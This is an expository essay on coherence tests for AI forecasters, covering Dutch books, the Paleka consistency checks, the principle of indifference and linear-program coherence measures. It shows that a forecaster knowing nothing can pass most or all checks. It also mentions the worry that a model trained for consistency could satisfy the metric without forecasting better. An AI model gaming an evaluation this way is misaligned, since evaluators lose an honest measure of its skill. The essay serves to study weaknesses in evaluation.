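# Uninformative forecasts that pass coherence tests

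## What coherence tests ask of a forecaster

A coherence test checks whether a set of probability forecasts are consistent with one another, so it can be scored without knowing what eventually happened. Researchers who evaluate AI systems as forecasters have adopted such tests because waiting for the events can take years. But a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can pass many of these tests, sometimes with a perfect score. Meteorologists were already worried about a closely related problem in 1950.

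### Forecasts, outcomes and scores

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely a yes-or-no question is to turn out yes. A forecast of 0.7 for "Will it rain in Boston tomorrow?" means that rain is a little more than twice as likely as a dry day. The forecaster can be a person, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text), or a fixed rule such as "answer 0.3 to everything". The forecast can be scored once the outcome is known.

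The usual score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the difference between forecast and outcome, squaring it, and averaging over all the questions, where the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to something that happens, 0.3 to something that does not and 0.6 to something else that does not. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and the Brier score is their mean, about 0.15. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier's own formula added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so his figures are exactly twice those on the modern scale.)

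Brier chose squared error because earlier grading schemes had tempted weather forecasters to improve their scores by announcing something other than what they expected. Under squared error, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects the best score from reporting 0.7. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The base rate of a set of questions is the share whose answer turns out to be yes. In Brier's worked example it rained on three of ten occasions, so the base rate was 0.3. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.3 happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Brier warned that how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are.

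### Coherence and the Dutch book

Coherence can be checked before the outcome is known, whereas scores and calibration require outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI forecaster that puts the chance of a Democratic win in a presidential election at 0.6 and the chance of a Republican win also at 0.6. These forecasts are incoherent because both parties can't win, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

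A possible world is one complete way that all the questions in a set could turn out together. If the questions are whether the Democrat will win and whether the Republican will win, there are three possible worlds: the Democrat wins, the Republican wins, or somebody else does. A set of forecasts is coherent if you can spread a total weight of 1 over the possible worlds so that each forecast equals the combined weight of the worlds in which the answer to its question is yes. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 are incoherent because the first two worlds would need a combined weight of 1.2. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.48 are coherent, with the remaining 0.02 going to the world in which somebody else wins.

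The same fault can lose the forecaster money. Suppose each forecast is a price, so a forecaster who gives the Democrat a 0.6 chance of winning will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrat wins for $0.60. If the forecaster also gives the opposite outcome 0.6, a trader can sell them tickets on both outcomes for $1.20, and only one ticket will pay $1.

| Possible world | The two tickets pay | Forecaster's result |
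|---|---|---|
| The Democrat wins | $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| The Republican wins | $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| Somebody else wins | $0.00 | −$1.20 |

The trader needs no opinion about the election. Each ticket is fair at the forecaster's own odds, but together they form a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the forecaster money whoever wins. With forecasts of 0.50 and 0.48, the tickets are not a Dutch book. They cost $0.98 together, so the forecaster gains two cents if either big party wins and loses 98 cents otherwise. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who gave the word "coherent" this use, proved that forecasts avoid every Dutch book exactly when they fit some probability distribution over the possible worlds.

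The argument matters even if no money changes hands. The threat of losing money is a poor reason to be coherent, since a forecaster can decline to bet, and a clever trader may never turn up or may take the losing side by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers a long dispute over what the sure loss proves about rationality. Testing requires only the modest conclusion that the forecaster's two numbers cannot both be right, because together they mean paying $1.20 for something worth at most $1.

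A coherence check applies this reasoning to a small group of logically related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give a football example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 0.5 probability of winning the World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 0.5 probability of surviving the group stage, since a team must survive the group stage to win. Software engineers had long tested programs this way, running them on related inputs and checking that the outputs were related as they should be, a method they call metamorphic testing. Paleka and Sudhir's group later listed ten such checks for forecasts, starting with the rule that the probabilities of yes and no must add up to 1.

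A coherence violation shows that at least one of the forecaster's answers is wrong, though not which one, while passing the test shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. A single forecast about an uncertain event always passes, because any probability from 0 to 1 is coherent unless the answer to another question constrains it. The errors a test can detect therefore depend on which questions the evaluator asks together.

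### Why evaluators want a test without outcomes

The straightforward way to grade a forecaster is to ask it about the future, wait, and score its answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but points out that it can take months or years. Settled questions are also scarce. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, says in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that the Good Judgment Project, the best-known forecasting tournament for people, yielded about 500 questions in four years. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) adds that a developer who changes an AI forecaster's instructions today learns whether the change helped only a few months later, when the news, the mix of questions and the competing systems have all changed. The gaps between good systems'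 scores are also small, and halving the uncertainty about a gap takes four times as many questions.

Waiting for outcomes is impractical for long-range questions. When Paleka and Sudhir's group published their checks in 2024, they included a set of questions that resolve in 2028. A developer could compute a coherence result on those questions the same day, without waiting for them to resolve.

An obvious shortcut is backtesting, in which the model answers old questions as if it were some past date and is scored at once against what happened. But the model's training text may include material written after the event, which can leak the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026) stress in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this can happen even if the question itself never appears in the training text. Ordinary news coverage of a recession is enough to give away the answer to "Will this country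 enter a recession by the end of 2023?" Partial leakage also improves the score. If leaked text moves a forecast halfway towards the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls by three quarters.

Questions and search tools can also leak information about the answers. The 2025 paper on pitfalls gives the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which was a reasonable question in 2021. If an evaluator asks it in 2025 and the model can tell that the grader already has the answer, the model can infer that the answer is no without considering her health, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Limiting search engines to pages from before a given date is unreliable because web pages change without changing their dates, and because the ranking of old pages reflects what later became important. Even the training cutoff, the date after which a model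 supposedly knows nothing, is a weak guarantee, since developers publish it to tell users where answers become unreliable.

Evaluators can fix some of this. FutureSearch runs its agents against a frozen copy of the web and uses questions that were settled after the models' training ended. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from skill, but they also show that an evaluator can estimate how much leakage inflates the scores by using one trustworthy outside reference, such as a comparable model that was certainly not trained on the answers. None of these repairs works for ten-year questions. To know the outcome today, the evaluator has to set the forecast date ten years back, and every current model has trained on text from those ten years. Other questions have no useful past cases. Paleka and Sudhir's group note that before 2020, nobody had a stock of settled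 questions about a modern pandemic.

Asking a good human forecaster to check a machine's answers made sense while people were clearly better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, so it involves some extrapolation. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found much the same on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and holds that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Whichever reading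 is right, human experts can no longer supply the answer key. Fluri et al. anticipated this in 2023, and it was their main reason for proposing the method. People who could not produce a better forecast than the machine can still see that it is inconsistent to give an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.6 as well.

### What coherence leaves open

Coherence is attractive for these reasons, but it does not measure knowledge. Forecasts are coherent if they match at least one probability distribution over the possible worlds, and any distribution will do. A forecaster who gave each of the two big American parties a 0.05 chance of winning and a candidate from outside both a 0.90 chance would be coherent, and no Dutch book would exist against them. The forecast would still be absurd given a century and a half of election results, which the test does not use.

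*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes an economist's case for using coherence to evaluate and train language models, and its list of limitations begins with "Coherence is not enough." Andrews adds that a model can be coherent but poorly calibrated, or well calibrated on many events but incoherent. Coherence requires that a model's answers be consistent with one another, while calibration and the Brier score compare those answers with what happened.

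FutureSearch replies that a forecaster can be coherent and wrong only if its forecasts describe a consistent but false world, which is hard because each forecast has to be defensible alone and all of them have to be wrong in a coordinated direction. This seems right for a forecaster that commits to specific claims. Someone who is badly mistaken about an election and then answers forty questions about the cabinet, the budget and trade policy will probably contradict themselves somewhere. But the reply doesn't apply to a forecaster that commits to no claims. FutureSearch concedes this in the same passage, saying that an agent that answered 50% to everything would be "perfectly consistent and useless".

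An uninformative forecaster is one whose forecasts do not separate the questions that turn out yes from those that turn out no. A forecaster can be wrong without being uninformative. One that gave 0.1 to everything that happened and 0.9 to everything that did not would have a terrible Brier score, but it would separate the two groups perfectly, and anyone who noticed could correct its forecasts by subtracting each from 1. Reversing an uninformative forecaster's answers in this way would still not separate the groups.

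Uninformative forecasts take several forms, each suited to a particular test. One is to give equal probability to every possible world. In the three-way election, each candidate gets one third, and where every combination of answers is possible, every question gets 0.5. The forecaster's answers are coherent because they all come from a single probability distribution over possible worlds.

A forecaster can also pass coherence tests by quoting the base rate every time. Brier observed that a forecaster with no skill in telling one occasion from another gets its best possible score this way. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is also calibrated.

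The remaining form applies when evaluators ask the same question repeatedly as the event approaches. A forecaster that uses its information well should not be able to predict whether its forecast will next move up or down, because if it expects its forecast to be 0.6 next week, its forecast should already be 0.6. Evaluators can therefore check whether forecasts drift predictably. A forecast that stays at 0.4 from January to the last day, whatever the news, passes this check because it never moves.

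## One half for every question

FutureSearch's agent that answers 50% to everything is coherent only as long as nobody asks it about combinations of events. For tomorrow's weather, for example, it gives 0.5 to rain in Boston and 0.5 to rain in Chicago but not Boston. These can't both happen, so the probability of rain in at least one of the cities must be their sum, which is 1, but the agent also gives that 0.5.

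The table shows how a forecast of one half for every question does on the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues published. P, Q and R are yes-or-no questions, and F(P) is the forecast on P. F(Q if P) is the forecast on a conditional question, which counts only if P turns out yes.

| Check | Rule | With 0.5 for everything | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | pass |
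| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), where P and Q mean the same | 0.5 = 0.5 | pass |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), where P implies Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | pass |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 1 = 1 | pass |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | pass |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | pass |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.5 against 1.0 | fail |
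| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | 0.25 against 0.5 | fail |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) × F(R if P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.125 against 0.5 | fail |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P if Q) × F(Q) + F(P if not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | pass |

So a forecaster that never reads the question passes seven of the ten tests. Some are easy to pass. The "and" and "or" tests only require a forecast within a range, and 0.5 sits at the edge of each range. Expected evidence requires the forecast on P to be a weighted average of two conditional forecasts, and any average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. Someone who thinks P and Q always happen together could even give 0.5 to P, to Q and to both together. But that person would have to give 0 to "Q but not P", and the constant forecaster gives it 0.5.

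### How large the failures are

A pass-or-fail test is too crude for real forecasters. A language model may give a candidate 0.48 on one run and 0.50 on the next, which is too small a difference to justify rejecting it. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure each violation by the profit a trader could make from it. A plain Dutch book can't measure this, because if the forecaster keeps trading at the same prices, the trader can repeat the winning bets forever and make as much from a tiny inconsistency as from a large one. So they treat the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, an automated bookmaker whose prices move as people trade. The economist Robin Hanson developed this idea for prediction markets.

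The forecaster's probability is the opening price, which a trader may change. Moving it from p to p′ earns the trader ln(p′/p) dollars if the answer is yes and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is no, where ln is the natural logarithm. The trader therefore makes money only by moving the price towards the truth. Each further step in the same direction risks more for a smaller gain, which keeps the profit finite. For every possible world, the trader adds up the profit over all the questions in the group, then looks for the new prices that make the lowest of these totals as large as possible. The arbitrage metric is this guaranteed profit, which is zero if the forecasts obey the rule.

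If a forecast gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, the trader's best move is to push the prices down to about 0.449 and 0.551, so that they add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the event and makes 11.7 cents on its opposite. If it doesn't, the trader makes 9.6 cents on the event and loses 8.6 cents on its opposite. The trader's net profit is about one cent either way.

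For the negation check the algebra has a closed form. With a forecast of a on the event and b on its opposite, the violation is

V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give V ≈ 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.51 give only 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01. They admit that they had to choose a threshold somewhere, and they chose the level at which a forecaster gives a Republican and a Democratic victory a total of 110%. The logarithm makes the metric stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.10, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, and the mostly linear measures in the earlier work of Fluri's group would have scored the two pairs alike. The arbitrage metric is 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, more than five times its value for 0.5 and 0.6.

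The conditional check has a similar formula. Let c be the product F(P) × F(Q if P), and d the forecast on "P and Q". Then

V = −2 ln( √(cd) + √((1 − c)(1 − d)) ).

The constant forecaster has c = 0.25 and d = 0.5. The two square roots are 0.354 and 0.612, their sum is 0.966, and V is about 0.069, nearly seven times the threshold. To collect that profit, the trader raises the probability of P from 0.5 to 0.577, raises "Q if P" to 0.634 and lowers "P and Q" to 0.366. The bet on "Q if P" is cancelled if P doesn't happen.

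| Possible world | Bet on P | Bet on "Q if P" | Bet on "P and Q" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both happen | +0.144 | +0.237 | −0.312 | +0.069 |
| P happens without Q | +0.144 | −0.312 | +0.237 | +0.069 |
| P doesn't happen | −0.168 | 0 | +0.237 | +0.069 |

Most of the other checks have no simple formula, and Paleka and colleagues compute them numerically. For the constant forecaster, the "but" check can be worked out by hand. The trader moves P and "Q but not P" to one third each and "P or Q" to two thirds, and makes 17 cents in every world. On the double conditional check, the trader makes about 18.5 cents.

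Another metric, called frequentist, compares the size of a violation with the error that chance would produce in an imaginary forecaster. This forecaster runs a good simulation of the world many times and reports how often each event occurred, so its forecasts contradict each other slightly. With 400 simulated runs and a 99% margin, the cut-off is 0.129. A pair such as 0.5 and 0.59 measures 0.128 and passes, so the cut-off roughly matches the arbitrage threshold. The constant forecaster's failures measure 0.58 on "but", 0.41 on the conditional and 0.69 on the double conditional.

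Despite these large violations, the constant forecaster does well on average over all ten checks, with a mean arbitrage violation of about 0.042 and a failure rate of 30%. Paleka and colleagues reported full results for o1-mini, a 2024 model that they described as one of the best reasoning models so far. Its mean violation was 0.06, and it failed about 46% of the checks built on questions from forecasting platforms and 48% of those built on news articles. The frequentist average was also lower for the constant forecaster, at about 0.17 compared with 0.25 for o1-mini. The model contradicted itself slightly almost everywhere, including on 58% of the platform questions paired with their own negations, where the constant forecaster never contradicts itself. An evaluator who had only these averages would have chosen the constant forecaster over o1-mini, even though it ignores the question. Newer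 models may do better.

### Constants other than one half

The value 0.5 matters only for the negation check. A forecaster that always gives 0.4 assigns an event and its opposite a total of 0.8, a violation of about 0.041. With the tolerance of 0.01, any constant between roughly 0.45 and 0.55 passes. Any constant c would also pass the other six checks that 0.5 passes. For example, the expected evidence rule becomes c = c × c + c × (1 − c), which is true for every c, and the and-or rule becomes c + c = c + c.

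A forecaster that always answers 0 satisfies nine of the ten rules, including the three that the constant 0.5 breaks, because zero plus zero and zero times zero are both zero. It fails only negation, since it gives 0 to both an event and its opposite. Under the logarithmic market maker, that violation is infinite, because a trader can buy both sides for nothing and one of them must pay. Counting how many rules a forecaster satisfies can therefore be badly misleading, and the size of the violations matters too.

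### Equal weight on every possible world

The constant forecaster fails because it gives compound questions the same probability as simple ones. The fix follows from the definition of coherence. The forecaster can list the possible worlds, give each the same weight, and answer every question with the share of worlds in which the answer is yes.

If three questions P, Q and R can turn out in any combination, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds, and the forecaster gives each a weight of 1/8. Each question is true in four of them, so each gets a forecast of 0.5. P and Q are both true in two worlds (0.25), at least one of them is true in six (0.75), and Q is true without P in two (0.25). All three are true in one world (0.125). For a conditional question, the forecaster looks only at the worlds where the condition holds. P is true in four worlds and Q is true in two of those, so "Q if P" gets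 0.5. "R if P and Q" gets 0.5 in the same way.

| Check | Equal-weights forecaster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | pass |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | pass |
| Consequence ("P and Q" implies P) | 0.25 ≤ 0.5 | pass |
| And-or | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 | pass |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 | pass |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 | pass |
| But | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 | pass |
| Conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | pass |
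| Double conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | pass |
| Expected evidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | pass |

Every rule holds exactly, so the violation is zero on both metrics, and the forecaster still knows nothing about P, Q or R.

In practice the forecaster only has to recognise the form of a question, and doesn't need the list of worlds. When Paleka and colleagues build a compound question, a language model writes it out in ordinary English. One example starts "Will both of the following occur before January 1, 2028" and then names a US federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management and a nationwide Canadian AI policy. A forecaster could give 0.25 to any question that asks whether both of two things will happen, 0.75 to any that asks whether at least one will, and 0.5 to any plain or conditional question. It would give that example 0.25 without knowing anything about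 either country. A forecaster that follows these rules should get a near-perfect result on their benchmark for 2028, which has 900 questions and 3,000 checks.

For each check that combines separate questions, the benchmark's designers rated about 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the best 200, to avoid unrelated pairs such as SpaceX's valuation and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. When questions are related, the answer to one should shift the forecast on the other. The equal-weights forecaster gives Q a probability of 0.5 whether or not P happens, yet it still passes, because the conditional rule relates three forecasts without specifying how strongly P and Q are connected.

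Distributions with unequal weights can also be uninformative and pass the coherence tests. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap built a theory of probability on lists of worlds like this one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains it with an eight-world example. In it, three yes-or-no questions ask whether each of three things has a certain property. Carnap gave 1/4 to each possible number of yeses (none, one, two or three), then divided each quarter evenly among the worlds with that number. All-yes and all-no get 1/4 each, and the six mixed worlds get 1/12 each, whereas equal weights would give every world 1/8.

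If the three questions are whether each of three launches of a new rocket will succeed, both ways of weighting give each launch a 0.5 chance. After one success, Carnap's weights raise the chance for the second launch to 2/3, and after two successes they raise the chance for the third to 3/4. Equal weights keep the chance at 0.5, so only Carnap's forecaster can learn from experience. Before the first launch, neither forecaster knows anything about rockets, yet their chances of three successes in a row differ by a factor of two (0.25 for Carnap's weights and 0.125 for equal weights). Carnap's numbers satisfy all ten rules just as exactly as the equal-weights numbers do. For the double conditional, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

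### Which worlds to count

So far any combination of answers was possible. When one answer rules out another, the forecasts depend on what the forecaster chooses to count as one world. In the earlier football example, winning the World Cup (P) implies surviving the group stage (Q), so there are three worlds: Argentina wins the tournament, survives the group but doesn't win, or goes out in the group. Equal weights give P = 1/3 and Q = 2/3.

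But the forecaster could equally have counted going out in the group as two outcomes, finishing third and finishing fourth. That would make four worlds, and both forecasts would change.

| How the forecaster lists the worlds | Wins the World Cup | Survives the group |
|---|---|---|
| Wins; survives without winning; goes out in the group | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, with the group exit split into third and fourth place | 1/4 | 1/2 |
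| The same as the top row, with "survives without winning" split into losing the final and going out earlier | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| One world for each place in a final ranking of 32 teams | 1/32 | 1/2 |

Every row is coherent and passes the consequence check. The bottom row is a respectable forecast for someone who knows nothing about Argentina, because it takes into account how many teams are in the tournament. Using that information doesn't improve its result on the coherence checks.

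Philosophers have argued about this for a century under the name of the *principle of indifference*, which holds that if you know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, you should give them equal probabilities. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the idea in 1814 when he defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in its favour divided by the number of all equally possible cases. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 but criticised it, warning straight after stating it that it can lead to contradictions.

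Keynes's simplest example, which Norton discusses in *Problems for Probability*, involves a book whose cover nobody has seen. You have no more reason to expect the cover to be red than not-red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so the total is already 3/2 without counting any other colours. These are the probabilities the constant 0.5 forecaster would give, and a trader could sell it tickets on the three colours for $1.50 in total when at most one of them can pay out its dollar. Another of Keynes's examples, which Norton discusses in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), depends on how the possibilities are listed. If a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, France gets 1/3. If Ireland and Great Britain are grouped as the British Isles, France gets 1/2.

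Always using the most finely divided list of possibilities doesn't solve the problem, because that list is sometimes wrong and sometimes doesn't exist. Two coins can show no heads, one head or two heads, which suggests 1/3 for each. But one head can come about in two ways, so the finer list has four cases of 1/4 each. Norton accepts that this is right for tossed coins, but only because we know how tossing works. If a coin collector has laid out two rare coins in a display case, very likely so as to show both sides, then one head and one tail is close to certain. For colours there is no finest list, because any band of wavelengths can be split into narrower bands. Spreading probability evenly over wavelength doesn't help, because that spread is uneven over frequency, and we know nothing about an unseen book that would favour one over the other.

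The same trouble affects quantities that forecasters do get asked about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot seems to be 1/2. But that is the same event as having a face of under a quarter of a square foot, which seems to have a chance of 1/4, and a volume of under an eighth of a cubic foot, which seems to have a chance of 1/8. Some defenders reply that one description may be more natural than the others. Norton answers with the example of a mixture of wine and water in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water then has the same range, so any reason for choosing one ratio applies equally to the other. Yet spreading probability evenly over the water-to-wine ratio gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water than wine, while spreading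 it evenly over the wine-to-water ratio gives 1/3.

Norton also has a case with finitely many possibilities, which is closer to a set of yes-or-no questions. Somebody has picked one square on a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. You could give each of the five rows a probability of 1/5, or each of the five columns, but not both. The top and bottom rows are single squares in the central column, so if each row gets 1/5, the central column gets at least 2/5.

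The principle still has defenders, who say that equal probabilities are how a reasonable person manages ignorance, since any unequal assignment would claim some knowledge. In a game with a prize behind one of three doors, hardly anyone worries about other ways to describe the doors, which seems fair because somebody has set up the possibilities in advance. In forecasting, though, whoever lists the possible worlds has to decide what to include. Norton (2008) argues that equal probabilities are proper only for someone who knows enough to pick the right list, and who is therefore not completely ignorant.

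### The constant forecaster as a picture of ignorance

If equal weights already carry some knowledge, they can't represent complete ignorance. Norton argues that the only way to represent it is to give the same degree of belief to every proposition that logic leaves open, including combinations of them. Splitting an outcome into parts, merging two outcomes, or swapping a proposition with its negation then makes no difference. He says explicitly that this state of belief is not a probability distribution, because the degrees of belief in the parts of an outcome don't add up to the degree of belief in the whole.

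The constant 0.5 forecaster expresses this state of belief as probabilities. Its forecast on Argentina stays at 0.5 no matter how anyone lists the worlds. However, it fails the "but" check, which tests whether the parts add up. The equal-weights forecaster passes that check, but its forecasts depend on the list. Any forecaster that has to give a single probability for each question will have at least one of these problems.

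That restriction comes from the format of the test. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, answers Norton by representing ignorance with a family of probability distributions instead of one, so that an ignorant person might give a range as wide as 0 to 1. Norton thinks such a family only imitates the state he describes, and does so imperfectly. The forecaster in a consistency test can't give a range at all, because the basic prompt that Paleka and colleagues used calls for a single number between 0 and 1 and nothing else. A model that knows a coin is fair and a model that knows nothing about the subject of its question may therefore both answer 0.5.

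### Whether a variety of checks helps

Paleka and colleagues recognize part of the problem, pointing out that a bad forecaster could do well on a single check and that forecasting 50% for everything passes the paraphrase, expected evidence and negation checks. They reply that passing a variety of checks should be "difficult without a consistent world model". They also propose drawing the checks at random for each question, which would make it harder to prepare for any one of them.

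The reply holds against the constant forecaster, which passes four more checks than they list but fails the "but" check and the two conditional checks by a wide margin. The equal-weights forecaster passes all ten. In one sense it doesn't refute the reply, because it has a consistent world model in which every world is equally likely. But if "world model" means some knowledge of how the world works, the reply is wrong. Passing all ten checks takes a grasp of "and", "or", "not" and "if", plus some arithmetic, but no knowledge of politics or rockets. Those skills are real, and o1-mini evidently lacked a good part of them.

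Random sampling doesn't change this, since a forecaster that passes all ten checks passes any selection from them. Another of their suggestions is more demanding. They worried that a model trained to be consistent would learn to satisfy the metric without forecasting any better, so they proposed an adversary that writes new checks the model is likely to fail. Such an adversary could catch the forecaster that uses only the form of a question. For a presidential election, that forecaster gives the Democrat 0.5, the Republican 0.5 and "both of them win" 0.25. These numbers satisfy all ten rules, although the candidates can't both win. The adversary could compare "the Republican wins and the Democrat doesn't" with "the Republican wins", which means the same thing. The forecaster gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.5, so it fails the paraphrase check with a violation of 0.069.

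To fix this, the forecaster has to learn that only one candidate can become president, but it needs no polls. It can give 1/3 to each of the three worlds in the earlier election example. All its answers then come from one distribution, so neither the adversary nor a test that covers every rule of probability can find a contradiction. But the forecaster still rates a president from outside the two big parties as likely as a Democrat.

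## Stock-return forecasts tested against every rule of probability

The ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used cover only some of the rules of probability, but an evaluator can test a set of forecasts against all of them at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, using forecasts of daily stock returns from 15 language models.

### Coherent forecasts as mixtures of worlds

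The test relies on de Finetti's theorem that a set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent. The proof is short if you write each world as a list of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for every question that turns out yes. In the election example, the three worlds are (1, 0) if the Democrat wins, (0, 1) if the Republican wins and (0, 0) if someone else does. A forecast is a list of the same length, such as (0.50, 0.48).

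That forecast comes from giving the three worlds weights of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, since 0.50 × (1, 0) + 0.48 × (0, 1) + 0.02 × (0, 0) = (0.50, 0.48). Any distribution over the worlds gives a forecast that is a weighted average of their lists, because the probability of a yes is the total weight of the worlds that have a 1 in that place. So the coherent forecasts are exactly the mixtures of the possible worlds. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) credit this step to de Finetti and prove it in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. On a graph, the three election worlds are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent forecasts fill it.

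If a forecast is a mixture, no set of bets at its prices can form a Dutch book. When the worlds are weighted as in the mixture, each ticket pays on average exactly what it costs. The trader's average profit is therefore zero, so the profit can't be positive in every world.

The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point of the triangle is (0.5, 0.5). On each question, the trader sells tickets to the forecaster if the forecast is higher than the nearest point and buys them if it is lower, in proportion to the gap. Here the gap is 0.1 on both questions, so the trader sells equal numbers of both tickets, which is the Dutch book from the election example. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives the construction for any number of questions. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) quotes de Finetti as saying that a forecast is coherent when no flat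 surface separates it from the set of possible points.

Andrews concludes from the theorem that a forecaster that passes this test has passed every possible coherence test of the same answers, so an evaluator gains nothing by checking those answers against more rules.

### The most a trader can guarantee

To get a measurement out of the theorem, Andrews and Sarkar have a computer search for the best Dutch book. The trader chooses a stake b on each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. If the forecast is p, a stake of b costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. The trader's profit in world j is therefore

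b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ),

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 if it doesn't. The computer looks for the stakes that make the smallest of these profits, over all the worlds, as large as possible. The stakes may add up to no more than 1, ignoring their signs. The answer is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked, and it is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

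This is a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the limits are both plain sums. Standard software solves such problems quickly, but the list of worlds can get long, since 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions produce about a million.

Capping the stakes limits the trader's profit, as the moving prices did in Paleka and colleagues' market maker, but it does not make the test stricter for forecasts near 0 and 1. On an event and its opposite, the trader earns five cents per dollar staked from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and the same from forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01.

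The guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the stated forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest gap on any single question. Suppose a coherent set of forecasts lies within d of the stated ones on every question. Any set of bets makes zero on average at the coherent prices, and each dollar staked can earn at most d more at the stated prices, so the trader can't guarantee more than d. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that when d is the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, some set of bets guarantees the full d.

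Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with one unusually incoherent set of answers about a stock's return on the next trading day. They express returns in standard deviations (roughly, the size of a typical daily move), calculated from the previous 60 trading days. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to "one or the other". The first two add up to only 0.7833, so the trader buys tickets on the small fall and the small rise and sells a ticket on the combination.

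| Next day's return | Ticket on the fall | Ticket on the rise | Ticket sold on either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Small rise | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Large move, up or down | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

The total stake on three one-dollar tickets is three dollars, so the profit per dollar is 0.0111. This is also the distance to coherence, because raising the first two forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them add up.

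The prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns, and the three forecasts equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimals. The model seems to have counted days, getting 47 when it counted the two groups separately and 49 when it counted them together. If so, the trader profited from a counting error, which has little to do with how well the model can predict the stock.

### Fifteen models and fourteen events

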